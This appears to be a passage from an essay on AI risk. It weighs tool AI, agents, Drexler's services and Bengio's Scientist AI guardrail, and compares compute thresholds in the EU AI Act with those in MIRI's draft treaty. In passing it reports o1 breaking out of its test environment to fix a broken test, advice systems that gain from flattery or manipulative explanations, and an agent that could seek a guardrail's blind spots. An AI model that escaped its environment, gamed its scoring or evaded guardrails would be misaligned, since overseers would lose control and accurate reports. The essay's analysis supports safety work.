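| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: explaining what a trained model does | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 |
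| Computational social choice: combining many people's preferences | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations: the theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Agent foundations, the area nearest to AGI theory, scores below interpretability but above two areas that are central to machine learning. Scores vary more within machine learning than between the two streams, so a researcher who wants to reduce the danger learns little from the name of the field.

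Critch's reasons also have less to do with *f* than the scores might suggest. He thinks technical research helps mainly by showing that a safety rule is feasible, which makes it harder for companies to tell regulators that they can't comply. Robustness scores low partly because companies already need it to sell their products. Results about agents could be misused, for example to manipulate people more effectively, but Critch gives the area his highest score for educational value because its researchers question assumptions that others working on safety take for granted. He estimated that MIRI's small staff had made about half the world's progress in the area.

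He also uses a calculation to explain why the foundations matter. Suppose AI systems perform some risky operation, such as one agent delegating a decision to another, a million times. If failures are independent, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for us to be even 55% sure that none of the million ends in disaster. Failures might well not be independent if every operation relies on copies of one trained model. For the same average failure rate, having no failures at all would then be more likely, but many copies could fail at once.

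## Whether keeping AI narrow keeps it safe

The 2012 case for a large difference in risk depends on the assumption that a narrow AI, even a very good one, does not come to pursue goals that conflict seriously with human interests. But a narrow AI with no goals of its own can still do great damage if somebody misuses it or if it makes a mistake that nobody catches in time. Such damage adds nothing to P(uFAI), but people who want to keep AI narrow for safety still have to count it.

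### Harm without a hostile goal

Specialised scientific models can be misused because of what they do well. A model that predicts how toxic a molecule is helps chemists reject dangerous candidate drugs, but the same predictions could help somebody looking for dangerous molecules. Making the model narrower would not remove this hazard. To turn a prediction into a weapon, somebody would still have to make the substance and use it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list new biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks among the possible misuses of AI. They work at MIRI and worry most about AI that escapes human control, and they think humanity could probably survive other kinds of catastrophe.

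Automation can also fail without anyone misusing it. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, finds this unsurprising, because a high-speed trading firm can't stay profitable with many people checking its programs' decisions.

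People who supervise the machine lose practice and start to approve whatever it proposes. Gwern blames most airline accidents on human error and doubts that pilots who oversee an autopilot make flying safer on balance. The accident figures can't show whether they do, because they include pilots' mistakes but not the accidents that pilots prevented.

Even correct advice can do harm. Suppose 4,000 people drive to work by two routes. One crosses a bridge near home and then follows a motorway. The other follows a different motorway and then crosses a bridge near the city. Each motorway takes 45 minutes, and each bridge takes one minute for every 100 cars. With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A navigation app then shows drivers a short street that connects the two bridges. The first driver to use it arrives in about 40 minutes, so others follow, until all 4,000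 cars are crossing both bridges and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who switched back to a motorway alone would need 85 minutes. The app gave each driver the fastest route available, but everyone's trip is now 15 minutes longer. Economists call this Braess's paradox, and Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it.

### Tool AI

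A well-known proposal for getting the benefits of AGI without the danger also used a navigation app as its model. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. He pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, yet has no reason to trick him. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and he decides whether to drive it.

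On this account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. The agent then carries out *A*, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose to have the program display *A* instead of carrying it out.

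A tool of this kind need not be narrow in any of the four senses distinguished earlier. Karnofsky wanted to restrict the AI's actions, but the "tool-AGI" he imagined could advise on nearly anything, including how to build a safe agent.

He also answered some objections in advance. If a tool needs more data, it can report this and leave people to collect the data. If it helps improve its own design, programmers can stop the process after a set number of rounds and have a better tool.

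Critics focused on the display step. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. No biologist can confirm that by reading the sequence, and a full record of the calculation might run to billions of steps. So the program has to select what to show people, and somebody has to specify what makes one explanation better than another. If the program scores explanations by their effects on the reader, it may favor manipulative ones.

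*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a partial answer, which is to score a program's advice on its results given that people follow it. For example, a program might advise patients and choose how to describe each treatment. Treatment A is worth 10 points to a patient who follows it, but only half of patients do. Treatment B is worth 8, and a flattering description persuades 90% to follow it. If designers score the program on average results, B beats A by 7.2 to 5, so the program benefits from flattery. If they score it on results given that the patient follows the advice, A beats B by 10 to 8 and flattery gains nothing. Drexler concedes that commercial competition may still favour programs with appealing messages. The change also doesn't address harmful side effects that the score leaves out.

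*Tools want to become agents* observes that the best plan for reaching a goal uses all of the owner's resources well, and the AI is one of the most powerful of them. An AI used only as a tool might therefore honestly advise its owner to let it act as an agent. A person would still have to agree, but Gwern thinks many people would.

### Why competition favours agents

Gwern's economic argument is that the better an AI is, the more its owner gains by removing people from its decisions, because people slow it down. Suppose a program needs one second to propose a decision and a person needs one second to approve it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If a better program needs only a hundredth of a second, a decision with human approval still takes 1.01 seconds, and removing the person makes it 101 times as fast.

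Chess went through this change. When people and programs first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human partner mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to look at. For example, a program might have to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses. If it picks each test itself, it can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests. If the results arrive in random order, it needs about 667 on average. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act, which makes it a tool.

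The intelligence argument is a weaker reason for alarm than it looks. Choosing the next dose is an action only in a minimal sense, and it gives a program no reason to take over the laboratory. Many of Gwern's other examples are similar, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to spend on a calculation. They suggest that good systems will make many small choices, not that they will pursue goals in the world for years. The proof also assumes, as Gwern notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act.

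The economic argument has held up much better, since the leading AI companies now build agents and sell them to the public. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training models to be effective makes them behave more like agents. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it makes safety depend on enforcing a rule rather than on how tools work.

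Tools might even make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that a harmless planning program could greatly strengthen whatever agent later uses it. It therefore considers speeding up research on agents, so that they arrive while planners are still weak. This would be unwise unless people learned from early agents how to control later ones.

### Scientist AI

Training a model only to predict does not guarantee that it will be a tool rather than an agent, because a model that predicts human writing learns to imitate people, who are agents. Gwern thought this danger was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at playing characters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposes *Scientist AI*, a system trained to explain what people do instead of imitating it.

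AIXI joins a predictor to a planner. Scientist AI would keep something like the predictor and leave out the planner. One part, the world model, produces theories that could explain the data. The other, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory, question)

Bengio and his co-authors want to use the system to help human scientists, to study how to build smarter AI safely, and to act as a *guardrail* that checks what an AI agent proposes to do. Suppose an agent proposes to change the settings of a power station. A theory with 90% of the weight gives a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and a theory with the other 10% gives a 20% chance. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% blocks the action. If the guardrail used only the more likely theory, it would allow the action.

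The design includes several precautions against an agent forming by accident. The training objective stays fixed and does not depend on how the system's answers affect the world. Operators can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. Without this precaution, an election forecast might help bring about the result it predicted, and the system could become more accurate by steering events. However, a forecast made this way can be wrong once it is published. If a candidate has a 48% chance of winning when nobody sees a forecast and a 52% chance when people do, the system answers 48%.

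Turning Scientist AI into an agent on purpose would be easy. A programmer could ask it how likely each available action is to achieve some goal, then have another program carry out the one most likely to succeed. The precautions do not prevent this, and people would do it for the economic reasons Gwern gives. Using the system as a guardrail is a sensible response because it assumes that agents will exist, but it protects only against agents whose owners install it.

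The guardrail also has to be right in unusual cases. The training objective has a single best solution, and Bengio and his co-authors argue that more computing power brings the system closer to it, making Scientist AI safer as it grows. But Li and Teng's result about approximations of Solomonoff induction also applies here, so a predictor can be excellent on average and very poor in rare situations. A capable agent trying to get past the guardrail would look for those situations. Bengio's team would train the system to estimate how reliable its own answers are, which should help if those estimates are accurate in rare cases.

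The same paper suggests weaker measures for people who build agents anyway. They could confine an agent's knowledge to one field, limit what it can do, or have it make only short-term plans. Planning only a short way ahead would also weaken the agent's incentive to fake a reward in the camera example.

### Narrow services joined together

Drexler proposes getting general usefulness from many specialised systems, an arrangement he calls *comprehensive AI services*. His main example is translation. A translation service receives a text, returns another text and then stops. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but optimising it for quality and low cost pushes it to apply that knowledge to the text it was given. Other services would interpret people's requests, suggest designs, test products and monitor them in use, and another would develop new services.

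The objection in the 2012 thread about the car with a guitar-playing module is that a fixed set of modules cannot do a task that none of them covers, such as holding a conversation. This objection doesn't apply to a set that includes the development service, because that service can build the missing module.

The joined services are therefore not narrow in competence, and Drexler describes the whole as a form of general intelligence. For example, ten services could each be expert at a different task, with a simple program sending every request to the right one. By the standards of Morris and colleagues, each service would be narrow, but the combination would be general over those ten tasks. A regulator who capped the breadth of each service would not have capped the breadth of the whole system.

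Whether a system of narrow services is dangerous depends largely on what coordinates them. A program that forwards one request and keeps no record of it has nothing to protect, but one with a memory, a budget and instructions to raise a company's profits over five years could hire services, commission new ones and plan around obstacles. This second program would have most of the features that worry Cohen and colleagues, even if every service it used were as limited as a translator.

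Drexler expects people to keep making such strategic decisions themselves, because competition gives them little incentive to hand the decisions to AI. This is plausible where decisions are slow. A board that meets once a month loses little by spending a day on an AI's advice, while a trading firm would lose far more. But keeping people involved becomes a greater disadvantage if rival companies make their strategic decisions in minutes.

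He also warns that the services could help malicious people or make it easier to build dangerous agents, and says researchers need to study how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". His analysis has held up better than his forecast that developers would do best to build broad abilities out of focused ones. The leading companies instead trained broad language models first and then used the same model for translation, programming and coordination.

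### Where laws and treaties draw the line

All three proposals allow AI systems to be broadly competent but restrict how they act. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have mostly done the opposite, basing their rules on how broad a system's abilities are or how much computing power is used to train it.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", according to *General-purpose AI models*, a page from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a regulator. Since no standard test of generality exists, the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a rough guide. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³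 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each piece of text.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that models for transcription, sharpening images, weather forecasting or games fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model if they lack broad abilities, however much computing power they used, and that a smaller model can count if it is broad enough. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as safety testing and reporting incidents. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

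The EU's guide would probably misclassify a broadly capable system that controls robots or plays many games, because it produces movements rather than language or pictures. The legal definition could still cover such a system, but only after somebody examined it. The definition also excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market, so a laboratory's most capable model might not count while it stays there. A company that retrains somebody else's model also takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power. Retraining GPT-4o on the 6,000 bad answers that made it misbehave on unrelated subjects would need a minute fraction of that.

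A public statement in late 2025, backed by tens of thousands of people, set a much higher threshold. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. This threshold is also based on competence, but it requires both great breadth and superhuman performance. The ban would not cover a system that was far better than any person at hacking and AI research but mediocre at most other things, because it would not be superintelligent. It would cover a superhuman Scientist AI, although its designers intend it as the safe alternative.

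Scher and colleagues wrote a draft treaty that tries to make such a ban enforceable. It defines superintelligence by what it could do, namely "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that, and the drafters say they would rather limit capabilities directly but cannot predict them before training. They use computing power as a proxy, with much lower limits than the EU's:

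| Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Usually not general-purpose | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Usually not general-purpose | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | General-purpose if it generates language, images or video | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | The same | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk if general-purpose | Prohibited |

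The draft also prohibits further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Chips worth half a million dollars at 2025 prices could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small group would struggle to cross the upper limit in secret.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for potentially risky models. That suits the EU's rules, where a large weather model flagged by the threshold can pass a second check. Under a ban, flagging a harmless model would stop useful work, so the treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The drafters were evidently willing to permit agents with narrow competence, such as self-driving cars.

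A fixed limit also becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. A December 2025 post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the computing power needed to match earlier models may fall 60-fold a year, which would shorten the period to about 14 months.

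The treaty therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. It permits and encourages work on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as that work does not advance general abilities. So the treaty decides what to permit mainly by the researchers' aim, and what to restrict mainly by how general the technique is.

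These two tests can give opposite results for the same project. The transformer came out of work on translation, an application the treaty would encourage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The treaty is meant to prevent advances of this kind. For such cases, the draft would have each country set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. Inspectors would then depend on researchers to recognise what they had found and keep quiet about it.

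The research rules could also cover AGI theory, because they apply to any approach that would materially advance superintelligence. They would presumably allow a proof about AIXI with no practical use but ban an effective approximation that needed little computing power. The limits on computing power would do little to help detect that approximation if it ran on ordinary hardware, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not survive if a method that needed far fewer chips succeeded.
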